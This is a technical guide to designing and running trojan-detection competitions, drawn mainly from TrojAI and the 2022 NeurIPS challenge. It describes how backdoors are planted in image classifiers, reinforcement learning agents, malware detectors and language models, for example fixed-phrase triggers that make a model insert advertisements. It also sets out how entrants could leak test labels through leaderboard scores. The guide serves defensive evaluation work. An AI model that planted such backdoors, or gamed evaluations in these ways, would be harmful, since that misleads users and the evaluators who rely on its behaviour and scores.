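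These effects can be local or global. A local trigger sits on an object and affects only that object. A global trigger can sit anywhere in the background and affects every object of a given class, so a patch on a wall could make all the zebras disappear. A detector that looks only for changes in an object's label could miss both kinds of trojan.

### Triggers that an attacker could produce

A polygon trigger is easy to paste onto a photograph, and an attacker could put a similar shape on a real sign. In other domains, organizers have to check that the trigger could occur in a real input, or a round may test for attacks that nobody could carry out.

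Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards, so organizers can plant a trojan by changing the reward. In TrojAI's LavaWorld, an agent crosses a grid to reach a green square and fails if it steps into lava. If it reaches the square at step *t* of at most *T*, it gets a reward of 1 − 0.9*t*/*T*, so arriving at step 20 of 100 earns 0.82. When the trigger is present, the trojaned agent gets this kind of reward for entering the lava instead of reaching the square.

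The agent sees a 7 × 7 patch of squares as whole numbers from 0 to 10. The test team's trigger multiplied every number by one constant and added another. For example, with constants of 3 and 5, a square coded 2 would become 11, which the ordinary game never produces. An attacker using this trigger would have to alter the signal between the agent's sensor and its network, and someone with that much access may have easier ways to cause harm.

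*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) distinguishes simple triggers from in-distribution triggers, which are made of things the environment can produce by itself. The paper treats planting a trojan as multitask learning, in which one agent learns both the normal task and the attacker's. TrojAI used an in-distribution trigger, a cross of five lava squares, in Randomized LavaWorld, a version of LavaWorld that scatters the lava at random. Once the agent had seen the cross, it got a reward for entering one of those five squares for the rest of the game.

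An attacker could set off this trojan by arranging objects in the agent's surroundings. The pattern can also appear by chance, so organizers have to choose a rare one, which gives the agent little opportunity to learn the trojan. TrojAI's organizers solved this by building a version of the environment that always showed the cross and mixing it with ordinary games during training.

They used the same approach in two other environments. In Colorful Memory, the trigger was a pattern of wall colours. The agent chose between two corridors after the pattern had passed out of view, so it had to remember seeing it. In the modified Safety Gymnasium, a wheeled robot drove to a target among moving cubes. If the cubes flanked or followed the robot in a particular formation, the trojan made it pursue an obstacle it should have avoided.

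Malware detectors raise a similar difficulty because many take only a list of measurements of a file as input. TrojAI's December 2022 round used 135 measurements for each PDF, such as the number of pages. To build a trigger, the organizers found the measurements that most influenced a clean model, chose between 3 and 30 of them, and set them to values that were either very common or very rare in the dataset. They then used software to check that a valid PDF could have those measurements, and discarded any example that failed.

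For this round the organizers used a clean-label attack, which leaves the labels of the poisoned examples unchanged. They put the trigger into some of the harmless files, which were already labelled "benign". The network learned to treat the trigger as a sign that a file was harmless, so an attacker could get malware past the detector by adding the trigger. Even a buyer who had the training data would find no wrong labels in it. For clean-label attacks, the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger.

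Other malware rounds restricted their triggers to parts of the input that an attacker could change safely. For Android apps, the trigger could change only the permissions and hardware components listed in an app's manifest file. For network traffic, it could change the content of a packet but not the header, which has to remain valid for the packet to travel. In the round on identifying packers, which are tools that compress or disguise programs, the organizers added a new section of arbitrary bytes to each Windows file.

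Organizers can also test their triggers against existing detectors before a round opens. For the Android round, the best existing method that TrojAI's organizers tried reached an AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 for one way of choosing trigger features. The result showed them that this choice would affect how hard the round was.

### Language-model triggers that gave themselves away

TrojAI's text triggers were words or short phrases that the organizers inserted into the input. Some were odd combinations of words, and others were common idioms. Readers are more likely to notice an odd combination, but ordinary users are more likely to type an idiom and accidentally set off the trojan. The organizers never tried a textual equivalent of the colour filter, such as a trigger that depends on the style of a whole passage.

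At first the organizers trained language models to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed piece of text. In the April 2024 round, this exposed the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". When the test team gave the model only the word "mercury", it always continued with "laboratory thermometer". The model had seen the phrase many times while the organizers were planting the trojan, but it would have seen it very rarely in its original training data.

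Language models learn to predict the next word, so training the model to respond to the trigger phrase also taught it to write the phrase. After the first word, the model gave each remaining word of the trigger an extremely high probability. The target text had the same flaw, since the model often completed it after producing its first word.

This made the search for triggers far easier. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word phrases, far too many to test, but a detector can test each of the 30,000 words as the first word and look for any that lead to a strange continuation with near certainty. Entrants could do this without knowing anything about the trojan's effect. Such a detector might work well on this round but fail on a trojan that an attacker had planted with more care.

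The organizers responded by changing the effect. They used an open Llama model to write alternative answers to the questions in an instruction-following dataset, and trained the trojaned models to give these answers when the trigger appeared. In one example, the model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises a fictional product related to the question. The trojaned models wrote advertisements that were not in their training data and often suited the question, so they had learned a general behaviour rather than a fixed text.

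With this design, a detector has no fixed target text to find. The trigger is still a fixed phrase, though, so the model may still recite it. This risk should depend on how organizers train the model. It learns to write the trigger if they train it to predict the user's question as well as the answer, but should be less likely to produce the trigger if they train it to predict only the answer, which still teaches it to respond to the trigger. Organizers can check for recitation before releasing a model by giving it the first word of each trigger and comparing its continuations with those of the base model.

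The attack success rate (ASR) is harder to measure when a trigger's effect varies. A program can check whether an answer contains a fixed target text, but when the effect is an advertisement, organizers need a way to decide whether the answer contains one, and any mistakes will affect which models they accept.

A trigger can also be a topic. Researchers have edited the weights of language models so that computer science, for example, sets off the trojan. No particular word is needed, so searching for a word that starts a suspicious continuation would probably fail. A topic is also much more likely than a fixed phrase to come up in ordinary use, which makes the trojan harder for an attacker to hide.

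### Poisoning rates and success floors

Organizers usually vary the poisoning rate between models. For the August 2020 round, NIST gives a range of 1% to 50%, measured as a share of the images in the target class. Dividing by the number of classes converts this to a share of the whole dataset, assuming the classes are equally common. The range becomes 0.2% to 10% of all training images for a network with 5 classes, and 0.04% to 2% for one with 25. Organizers should publish both figures, because a "50% poisoning rate" can sound far more extreme than it is.

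The range of poisoning rates also affects realism, because an attacker who wants to avoid notice would use the lowest rate that works. If organizers draw rates evenly between 1% and 50%, fewer than one model in five will have a rate below 10%, so most of the trojans will use more poison than an attacker would need. Organizers can correct this by drawing evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives about as many models between 1% and 7% as between 7% and 50%.

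A very low poisoning rate may fail to plant the trojan, and a high one can damage normal performance. For reinforcement learning, TrojAI's organizers found that each trojan tended to have a "sweet spot" in the mixture of clean and poisoned games, and that this depended on the environment, trigger, intended behaviour and training method. In the April 2024 language-model round, they used only two poisoning rates, 1% and 2%.

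An ASR floor then determines which trojans count as working. The floor is essential when entrants build the trojans themselves, as in the evasive track of the 2022 challenge, because they could otherwise escape detection by submitting networks with hardly any trojan. *Tracks* says that the server applied the 97% floor to the average ASR of the 200 networks in a submission, so a submission could pass with some weak trojans. For example, if 190 networks had an ASR of 99% and the other 10 had 60%, the average would be 97.05%. A floor for each network would prevent this, but one network that fell short by chance could then disqualify the whole submission.

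Organizers should test each trojan even when they plant it themselves. NIST told entrants that, because of a software bug, four models in TrojAI's first round were labelled "poisoned" but had no trigger in their training data. Two were in the training set and two were in the 100-model test set. If half of the test models were labelled as trojaned, even a perfect detector would probably have scored an AUC of about 0.98, because it could not have distinguished those two from the clean models. Measuring ASR on every model should catch this kind of mistake.

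A high floor also limits which triggers a challenge can include. A 2024 competition at the SaTML machine learning conference used an image classifier with 16 planted trojans. The four patch triggers had ASRs of 92% to 98%, and the four that changed the image's style had ASRs of 82% to 100%. The other eight used ordinary objects, such as a fork or a potted plant, and had ASRs of 18% to 43%. A 95% floor would have left five of the 16 trojans and excluded all eight that used ordinary objects, which an attacker could easily place in a scene.

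Experiments on rejected TrojAI models showed that detectors can do worse on weak trojans, especially in large language models. In the question-answering test, a detector's leaderboard score on strong trojans was a poor predictor of how much its score dropped on weak ones. A weak trojan may also need fewer poisoned examples, which makes it less conspicuous. Organizers could therefore keep some trojans that work unreliably and report the scores on them separately.

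The ASR can be mixed up with other settings, as another experiment by the Carnegie Mellon researchers shows. They examined 40 models trained for the April 2024 round, including some that the organizers had rejected. For each trojan, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether an input was setting off the trojan. A probe's best AUC in any layer had a correlation of 0.82 with the trojan's ASR, which suggests that strong trojans are easier to spot. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no linear relation.)

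Most of this came from where the organizers put the target text during training. The average AUC was 0.998 when the text came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it came at a random later point. The correlation between ASR and AUC was only 0.48 within the first group and −0.20 within the second. These probes test inputs to a model already known to have a trojan, so they do not show how well entrants' detectors would work. Still, an organizer who looked only at the ASR would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what made these trojans easy to spot.

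### Planning which combinations to train

To separate such effects, organizers must plan which models to train, because they can train only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. At five hours per model, a thousand A100 processors would need about 500 years to train one model for each of the 900 million combinations in the February 2021 image round. A random sample of a few hundred models will leave many gaps, and some settings will occur together by chance.

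A factorial design makes better use of a small sample because each model provides information about every setting. Suppose an organizer wants to study six settings with two values each, such as one trigger or two, and a low or high poisoning rate. There are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so 64 trojaned models can cover each combination once. For every setting, 32 models then have one value and 32 have the other, and the other settings are balanced between the two groups.

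If a detector is right on about 85% of the models, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two groups of 32 is √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 32) = 0.089, so the organizer could be fairly confident only about differences larger than 18 percentage points. Changing one setting at a time from a standard model would instead require seven kinds of model, with about nine of each, and the standard error would rise to 0.17. A factorial design with 256 models would reduce the standard error to 0.045, enough to detect a difference of about 9 points.

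Some settings do not apply to every trigger. A colour filter has no position or number of sides, so these can only be studied in the polygon models. If half of the 144 test models in the August 2020 round had a trojan, and half of those had polygons, only 36 could be used to study the polygon's size. Dividing them into four size ranges would leave nine in each. An organizer who wants to know how size affects detection would need to train more polygon models than filter models, or run a separate round on polygon size.

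Organizers also have to guess which settings matter. TrojAI's organizers planned the first-round population around trigger size, poisoning rate and network architecture, but NIST's *image classification jun2020* reports that none of these correlated strongly with the detectors' cross-entropy. TrojAI recorded an average of 50 parameters per round, so the test team could look for other explanations later. However, the team could not separate the effects of parameters that had varied together, and had to consider training more models to fill the gaps.

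Failed trojans can unbalance a design that started out even, so organizers should keep training models for each combination until enough of them pass the ASR floor. If a combination never produces a working trojan, they should drop it and report this, so that readers don't mistake its absence for a result about detectors.

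## Splitting the models and testing on attacks entrants have not seen

Once organizers have a balanced population of models that pass their checks, they decide which ones entrants may see. In most of its detection rounds, TrojAI split the models into three sets. It released the training models with labels so that entrants could build detectors. It kept the test models on its own server, ran the entrants' software on them and published the scores on a leaderboard. It also kept a holdout set, on which it ran the software less often, to check whether the leaderboard scores were inflated.

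### What each set guards against

A detector can do well on the training models without having learned anything about trojans. Suppose an entrant reduces each of 1,000 networks to 1,000 features and fits a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features. With that many features, the classifier can almost always match all 1,000 labels, even if they came from coin tosses. This is overfitting, and such a detector would be right about half the time on new models. The test set reveals overfitting because the entrant has never seen those models or their labels.

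The test set loses some of this protection every time an entrant gets a score back. Suppose an entrant submits 20 versions of a detector, all with a true AUC of 0.90, and the test set has 100 models. Each score then has a standard error of 0.032. If the versions' random errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.96 on average, which is 1.87 standard errors too high. Versions of one detector usually make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. If they share three quarters of the variance, the best will score about 0.93. The entrant can get this gain without cheating, by picking the version that happens to suit these 100 models. According to NIST's *Results* page, the leaderboard's main table showed each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, so every team's score there had some of this bias, and teams with more submissions tended to have more of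 it.

An entrant could also extract the labels on purpose. Suppose the software gives a probability of 0.5 to 99 of 100 test models and 0.9 to the other one. The average cross-entropy will be 0.687 if that model has a trojan and 0.709 if it is clean, so one submission reveals one label. It can reveal several if the entrant chooses the probabilities well. The total penalty over all the models is

total = C − Σ yᵢLᵢ

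where yᵢ is 1 if model *i* has a trojan and 0 if not, Lᵢ = ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] is the log-odds of the submitted probability pᵢ, and C depends only on the submitted probabilities, which the entrant knows. If three models get log-odds of 1, 2 and 4 and the rest get 0, each of the eight possible combinations of labels gives a different total. The software would have to tell the models apart on the server, for example by computing a checksum of each one's weights.

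Organizers can make this much harder by rounding the scores they publish. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) reported cross-entropies to at least 16 decimal places. The 95% confidence intervals were about ±0.1, so three decimal places would have been plenty for a ranking.

The holdout set guards against both accidental and deliberate tuning to the leaderboard, as long as entrants don't see their holdout scores while they are still working. If organizers reported a holdout score after every submission, entrants could tune to the holdout set just as they can to the test set.

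In its first round, TrojAI used the holdout set only at the end. To pass the round, a detector needed a cross-entropy below 0.3465 on the test set, half of what it would get by answering 0.5 every time. Five submissions that met this threshold, from four teams, went on to the holdout set, where they scored 0.225, 0.233, 0.281, 0.399 and 0.414. Because several submissions passed again, TrojAI concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test set. That seems right for the group, but two of the four teams missed the threshold on the holdout set. Their confidence intervals of ±0.12 and ±0.13 include the threshold, so chance could explain both failures. Submissions chosen for doing well on the test set would also be expected to do somewhat worse on the holdout set.

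TrojAI later kept all its rounds open to new submissions, and its test team ran them on the holdout set when it saw a reason to. The official results still came from the test set, which entrants had been submitting to all along.

In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, by contrast, entrants worked against a validation set, and the organizers ranked them on a separate test set. For the track on building evasive trojans, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) page explains that the validation leaderboard "does not determine the final ranking". The test phase opened on 17 October 2022, a week before the track closed. Of the track's 600 clean networks, 200 were for entrants to download, 200 for the validation leaderboard and 200 for the final ranking.

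This arrangement gives a cleaner ranking because entrants have little time to tune their work to the models used for it. TrojAI's approach suits a long research program better because teams could keep improving a detector and compare it with earlier ones on the same models. An organizer who follows TrojAI should decide in advance whether a poor holdout score changes the official ranking or is only published next to it.

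### Looking for overfitting in one round

TrojAI's test team tested for both kinds of overfitting in the February 2021 image round by running submissions on the round's 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. Detectors that had overfitted the training models would do much better on them than on the other two sets. Detectors tuned to the leaderboard would do much better on the test set than on the holdout set. The team examined how the scores of several groups of entrants changed from one submission to the next.

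The submissions from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers overfit the training models early on and then recovered. The group's first submission did poorly. The next three did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it beat the round. Submissions after that were slightly better, apart from one outlier that was probably caused by a bug, since the group submitted again almost immediately. The last three were much worse, perhaps because the group had started trying new techniques after beating the round.

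TrinitySRITrojAI's first submission scored little better than answering 0.5 every time. Its test and holdout scores then improved gradually, and in its last submission they improved again while the training score got worse. A related group, TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU, made many submissions without coming close to beating the round, and its method seems not to have suited the task.

The test team often found better scores on the training models than on the other two sets, but did not find test scores significantly better than holdout scores. It concluded that the groups had not overfitted to anything they learned from their test runs. This is reassuring, though the comparison could only have detected fairly large effects. In the first round, the 95% confidence intervals for cross-entropy were between ±0.08 and ±0.13 on 100 models. If the scores varied as much from model to model in the February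 2021 round, the interval for the difference between two independent sets of 288 models would be about ±0.07 to ±0.11, and smaller differences could not have been distinguished from noise. The comparison also covers only one round, and a detector's score could improve by less than that and still move it past a rival.

### Releasing fewer training models

In its first five rounds, TrojAI released at least 1,000 training models each time. In every later round, it released fewer than 400.

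| TrojAI round | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Images, February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Images, September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 |
| Network traffic, March 2024 | 384 | 48 | 48 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |
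| Removing trojans from language models, October 2024 | 2 | 21 | none |

The number of training models fell most sharply between the two sentiment rounds in spring 2021, to 48 in the April round. However, NIST also published a second batch of 96 training models for that round, which would bring the total to 144. The decline was also uneven. The organizers released 48 training models for the network-traffic round of February 2024, then 384 for the same task a month later.

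The organizers wanted detectors that worked more generally, and a test closer to the buyer's position. At the extreme, they released only one clean and one trojaned model, to see whether teams could adapt a general detector to a new kind of model from one example of each. In the published counts, however, the only round with two training models is the October 2024 round on removing trojans, and every detection round had at least 11.

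One clean model and one trojaned model are enough to set a threshold, but not to learn what a trojan looks like. Suppose a trigger inversion method finds the smallest patch that makes a network give any one label to every image. If this patch covers 12% of the image for the clean model and 3% for the trojaned one, the entrant might set the threshold at 7%. The pair gives a rough scale for this kind of network, but does not show how much clean networks vary. If their smallest patches cover from 5% to 20% of the image, the detector will raise false alarms the entrant could not have foreseen. The pair is even less useful for weight analysis, because two networks are far too few to train a classifier on.

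Releasing fewer models doesn't limit entrants to those models. The TrojAI tool for training trojaned models is public, and so are the leftover models from ten rounds, so a team with enough processors can build its own training set. A smaller release may therefore favour well-funded teams. The 2022 challenge forbade entrants to train additional trojaned networks for this reason. To test how well detectors work with scarce data, an organizer needs both a small release and a similar rule.

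### New models and new kinds of attack

Models that entrants have never seen may still contain a familiar kind of trojan. In TrojAI's August 2020 image round, for instance, the test set used different polygons from the training set, so a detector that had memorized the training polygons would have failed, but one that had learned to look for small, solid-coloured shapes could do well. A test on a new kind of attack would leave a type of trigger out of the training models, for example by using polygon triggers in the training models and slight geometric warping in the test models. Such a test measures whether a detector finds trojans in general or only the types its designers knew about.

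Organizers can easily mistake a good score on familiar attacks for evidence about new ones. NIST describes the 144 test models in TrojAI's August 2020 round as drawn from "an identical generating distribution" to the training models, and *image-classification-sep2022* uses the same words for that round's 216 test models. The documentation for these two rounds and the first round lists no trigger type that was in the test models but not the training models. NIST's *image classification dec2020*, which covers the third image round, describes the August design with adversarial training added. There is no sign that TrojAI tested detectors in these image rounds on a trigger type that entrants had no examples of.

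TrojAI introduced new kinds of trojan from one round to the next. The fourth image round opened on 17 December 2020, though the program's file names date it to February 2021. It added conditional triggers and models with several triggers, and TrojAI announced that it would automatically run every detector the teams were still sharing on the new test models. The September 2022 round added triggers that worked only with the right texture, and put many more harmless triggers into the training data of both trojaned and clean models.

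An advantage of changing the attack between rounds is that teams can see the new design, download examples and adapt. But the new round's leaderboard mostly measures how well their detectors perform after adapting. To find out how well a detector handles an attack its designers did not anticipate, organizers have to look at the old detectors' scores on the new models.

### Running detectors on other rounds' models

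The test team did this for the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, running the detectors from each round on the models of the other two. It chose image rounds because detectors are built for a particular task and kind of data, so an image detector cannot run on a text model. It scored the detectors by cross-entropy and compared the results with the score for always answering 0.5 and the score needed to beat the round. Many detectors did poorly even on their own round. The table gives the test team's findings for the groups whose detectors did well on their own round.

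| Round the detectors were built for | Group | Own round | Earlier rounds | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | – | A little transfer to December, poor on February |
| August 2020 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Good | – | A little transfer to both |
| December 2020 | ARM-UCSD | Good | Poor on August | Poor on February |
| December 2020 | TrinitySRITrojAI | A little worse than ARM-UCSD | A little better than ARM-UCSD on August | A little better than ARM-UCSD on February |
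| December 2020 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Several submissions good on August | None good on February |
| February 2021 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Good | Poor on both | – |
| February 2021 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Some submissions good on August and fair on December | – |

The test team had expected detectors to transfer better with each round, as teams encountered more kinds of models. It cited as evidence Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, whose detectors worked on a wider range of models over time. TrinitySRITrojAI's detectors did not, and those from February 2021 transferred poorly to both earlier rounds.

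The last two columns differ in a more important way. Detectors did well on another round's models only when that round was earlier, and the teams had been able to study the training models from earlier rounds for months. A February 2021 detector that does well on August 2020 models may do so only because its designers had learned from those models. The last column matters more to a buyer, because an attacker can use a method developed after the detector.

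Conditional triggers, which are harder for trigger inversion to find, help explain the poor transfer to February 2021. But detectors also transferred badly when the triggers stayed the same. TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020) describes the December 2020 models as identical to August's except for the addition of adversarial training. The organizers had moved on early from the August round, partly because of concerns about false positives in its data. The best August detectors carried over only a little to December, and ARM-UCSD's December detectors did poorly on August's models. Changing how the networks were trained was enough to make detectors worse at detecting trigger types they had already learned.

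The choice of metric may exaggerate the problem. Cross-entropy penalizes badly set probabilities as well as bad rankings, and a detector's probabilities can shift on a new population of models. Suppose a detector gives 0.1 to clean models and 0.9 to trojaned ones in its own round, for a cross-entropy of 0.105. In the next round it gives 0.8 to clean models and 0.99 to trojaned ones. It still ranks every trojaned model above every clean one, so its AUC is 1.0, but its cross-entropy is 0.81, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. The experiment reported only cross-entropy, so readers cannot tell which detectors had stopped working and which needed only a new threshold. An organizer who repeats it should also report AUC, because resetting a threshold is much easier than fixing a detector that no longer works.

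The cross-round results support NIST's warning that the leaderboard scores "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality" and apply only to the dataset used.

### Holding back a type of attack

An organizer can test detectors on an unseen attack within a single round by leaving one type of trigger out of the training models and reporting the scores on it separately. Suppose a test set has 144 clean models, 72 with familiar triggers and 72 with the new type. If a detector's true AUC is 0.90, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.026 for the AUC of each trojaned group against the clean models. A fall of 0.07 or more on the new type would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the round could not reliably detect a smaller one.

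A detector may score lower on a new attack type because it was not trained on that type or because the new triggers are harder to find. To separate these causes, organizers can train the same detector twice, once with examples of the new type and once without, and compare its scores on the same test models. This requires software that the organizers can retrain themselves. TrojAI required its official submissions to be able to retrain on a new population of similar models.

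If the organizers add harmless warping to the clean test models but not to the clean training models, the clean population changes along with the attack, and a rise in false positives would be difficult to interpret. The simplest solution is to include the harmless version of the new pattern in both sets of clean models, although this gives entrants a hint about the test attack.

### Letting entrants supply the attack

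The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge took its unfamiliar attack from one of its own entrants. In the first of two stages, teams in the evasive track submitted sets of trojaned networks for handwritten digits. The server ran three detectors on each set and scored it by the highest AUC any of them reached, so a lower score was better. For the final round, Mazeika and colleagues used the method of one of the best entries, from a team called NJUST, to make 1,000 new networks for the detection teams. Half had trojans, split evenly between patch triggers and triggers blended into the whole image.

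Mazeika and colleagues describe this method inconsistently, calling it the winning method in several places and one of the top three in another. Their results rank NJUST second, with a score of 0.526 against 0.493 for the team listed as Di Tang. They do not explain why they chose this method. The gap is small, because an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.029 with 200 trojaned and 200 clean networks, so the ranking is weak evidence of which method was harder to detect. Whether or not the organizers intended it, using the second-ranked method avoided giving Di Tang an unfair advantage. Di Tang also entered the final round, where it tied for first place, and would otherwise have been detecting trojans made with its own method.

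The design corrects for overfitting by the attackers. Teams in the evasive track could keep adjusting their networks against the server's three baseline detectors, just as detection teams can adjust to a leaderboard, so their scores showed only that they had learned to evade those three. The final round tested their networks against detectors the attackers had not been able to practise on. Entrants detected the trojans almost perfectly, while the baseline detectors did little better than chance.

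The final round was a narrow test of the detectors, because only the way of hiding the trojan in the weights had changed. The triggers were again patches and blended patterns, every trojan again sent all inputs to one target label, and the networks were all small digit classifiers. Teams also had some time to adapt, because the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) organizers published the final-round networks on 31 October, five days before the competition closed. Mazeika and colleagues do not state how many of the 1,000 networks came with labels, but one of the two top entries was a classifier that worked directly on the networks' parameters, which suggests that entrants had labelled examples to train on. If so, the round measured how quickly teams could learn to detect a new attack once they had samples of it.

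To test how well detectors work without samples of a new attack, an organizer could run the first-stage submissions unchanged on the new networks, then run them again after the teams retrain. The difference between the two scores would show how much a detector's success depended on training on samples of the attack.

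## Running the entries: sealed servers, compute limits and rules

Organizers can rerun an old detector on new models only if they have the detector. TrojAI's test team had the detectors because entrants submitted their software, which the team ran on sealed machines at NIST. This arrangement is known as sequestered evaluation. In the NeurIPS challenges and the Trojan Horse Hunt, entrants downloaded the models, ran their own detectors and uploaded a file of answers. This is much easier for both sides, but the organizers don't see how a team got its answers.

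### The path of a TrojAI submission

A TrojAI entrant first packed the detector into a container, a file that bundles a program with its libraries so that it runs the same way on another computer. The test team chose Singularity over the better-known Docker because Singularity containers run without administrator rights and are single files that are easy to copy and archive. The team also published a working example that entrants could adapt.

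The entrant then shared the file with a NIST account on Google Drive. Policy barred incoming connections to the test machine, so the machine checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied each new container into a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside the physical one) that had no network access. NIST's *Submission* explains that the system started the container once for each test model and read back a single number, the probability that the model had a trojan. If the container produced no number for a model, the system entered 0.5.

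The test team did not vet the containers, so it was running unknown code on government hardware. Virtual machines kept that code away from the host and from other teams' runs. Each team also had to name a contact at an institution, whom the test team could call if a container did something odd. This requirement is sensible, but it makes entry harder for people working alone.

Each virtual machine had its own processor cores, memory, disk and graphics processor. The first server had six Nvidia V100s, four for official runs and two for debugging. The test team later replaced them with four A100s, and NIST's *System Architecture* lists three slots for official runs and one for debugging. The debugging queue, called the Smoke Test Server, used a few public models and stopped each job after 30 minutes. Teams could use it to check that a container worked on NIST's machines before using an official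 run on it.

From the ninth round, containers also needed a "configure" mode, in which they relearned their parameters from a folder of labelled models instead of detecting trojans. Entrants had to list every setting they had tuned by hand, with its permitted range, so that the test team could vary the settings and retrain. NIST hoped that detectors would eventually configure themselves from examples alone, but did not expect the submissions of the time to do this robustly.

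Teams could skip these software checks by submitting to a "dev" leaderboard, which ran on the same models as the official test. This let teams try an idea before tidying up the code, but it also gave them more test scores to tune to.

### What sealing the test models prevents

The test team decided against sending the test models to entrants because the program's goal was automated detection, and people could have inspected the models by hand. An analyst might have noticed a strange output and worked out the trojan from it, which would not show that the entrant's software could do the same. But sealed evaluation does not measure what a skilled person could find with the same software. A buyer with one important model might well assign an analyst to it for a week, and the ESA organizers expect experts to examine any trigger that a tool recovers.

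The server also emptied the container's working folder after every model, so detectors could not easily compare one test model with the others. In the 2022 NeurIPS challenge, entrants had all 1,000 test networks at once, and the rules for CodaLab entrants let them use statistics of the whole batch, for example by clustering the networks. If half of the networks have trojans, two clusters of about 500 would strongly suggest a split between trojaned and clean networks, even without labels. A buyer checking a single network could not use this method.

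A container could leak information about the test models through its printed output, so NIST suppressed that output during official runs. But NIST also sent each team its counts of correct and false detections at every threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, so that the team could plot its results. These counts reveal far more about the test models than the average scores on the leaderboard do.

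If organizers report counts at 100 thresholds, a submission can reveal many of the models' labels. A container could use each model's checksum to pick one of 100 probabilities, such as 0.005 or 0.015. The change in the counts between two neighbouring thresholds would then show how many trojaned and clean models received the probability in between. With 50 models of each kind, about 60 of the 100 models would share their probability only with models of the same kind, or with none, so one submission would reveal about 60 labels that the next container could look up. The test and holdout scores from the February 2021 round gave no sign that anyone did this. Organizers could reduce the leak by reporting the counts at only ten thresholds.

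Even with the test models sealed, the contest also differs from the buyer's problem. From the tenth round, the server gave containers access to the clean dataset into which the organizers had inserted the triggers, and a buyer would not have that dataset.

### What it costs

Research code usually runs with its author nearby to restart it, but a container has to run unattended. When one failed to start, the entrant had to rebuild and upload it, wait for the server to find it, and then wait for the leaderboard page to update, which also took up to ten minutes. With these delays, fixing a missing library could take an afternoon.

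Entrants also had to adapt when the program moved from images to text, because the containers needed different inputs. TrojAI (2021), in *Round5 is Now Live*, told teams that the server would ignore every container they were sharing and that they had to upload new ones.

The organizers' budget for machines limits how many entries they can run. With three official slots and a limit of 36 hours per run, the server can complete 14 full-length runs a week. If 31 teams, TrojAI's largest turnout, each submitted one full-length run, the server would need more than two weeks to finish them. TrojAI limited how often teams could submit, and NIST showed on the leaderboard how long each team had to wait.

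In return, the organizers had a working copy of every detector. Majurski (2022) announced in *Leaderboard Updates* that the server would also automatically run each test submission on the training models, to help the test team look for overfitting. NIST's *License* allowed staff to use the containers in unpublished experiments to help design later rounds, so an organizer can check a planned trigger against the best current detectors before training a thousand models with it.

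### How a time limit restricts the search for triggers

The August 2020 image round gave each submission 24 hours for 144 models, an average of 10 minutes per model. For the December 2020 round, TrojAI doubled the number of models but raised the limit only to 36 hours, which reduced the average to 7.5 minutes. The limit applied to the whole run, so a detector could spend more time on some models than on others.

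Suppose that one trigger inversion search takes 1,000 gradient steps and the processor does 20 steps a second. These speeds are illustrative, since they depend on the network and the number of images. Each search takes 50 seconds, so the detector can do nine searches per model. The table shows how many searches it would need for networks of two sizes.

| Network and type of trigger | Searches needed | Time at 50 seconds each |
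|---|---|---|
| 5 classes, global trigger | 5 | 4 minutes |
| 5 classes, class-conditional trigger | 20 | 17 minutes |
| 25 classes, global trigger | 25 | 21 minutes |
| 25 classes, class-conditional trigger | 600 | 8.3 hours |

Only the first of these fits into 7.5 minutes. For a 25-class network with a global trigger, the detector would have to cut each search to 18 seconds or abandon unpromising labels early, as K-Arm does. K-Arm's smallest reported saving, 62%, would reduce the 25 searches to 475 seconds, still 25 seconds over the limit. Searching every pair of classes in 288 networks with 25 classes would take 100 days.

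A detector can also divide its time unevenly. If a five-second check of the weights is enough to classify three quarters of the 288 models, the remaining 72 can each have almost 30 minutes, enough for 35 searches. The server starts the container afresh for each model, so the detector's designer has to set the rule for dividing the time in advance and leave some margin.

A detector that runs out of time gets a worse score but can still pass. The server kills the job and assigns every unfinished model a probability of 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.693. A detector that averaged 0.20 on 216 models and left the other 72 unfinished would score 0.32 overall, below the 0.3465 threshold for passing TrojAI's first round. Organizers who want to know how well a detector works, separately from how fast it runs, should publish the number of unfinished models next to the score.

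The Anti-BAD Challenge was a 2025 contest on backdoors in language models. Its *Competition Rules* let teams use any resources during development, but in the final test phase their software had to finish within 24 hours on one A100. Only the top three teams have to submit code, so the organizers presumably check the limit on those submissions. This kind of limit restricts the compute needed to run the finished detector, but a well-funded team can still use as much as it likes to build it.

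### Uploading predictions

Organizers of a download-and-predict challenge need no graphics processors to run the entries and hardly any security. Entrants can use any software they like. Kaggle, the competition site that hosted the Trojan Horse Hunt, also gave them some free computing time. Anyone with an account could enter, and 217 teams did. Kotowski and colleagues report prizes of $600, $300 and $100. The 2022 NeurIPS challenge offered $50,000 but received submissions from only 70 teams, so prize money does not explain the difference. Kaggle has a large audience, and the easy format probably helped too.

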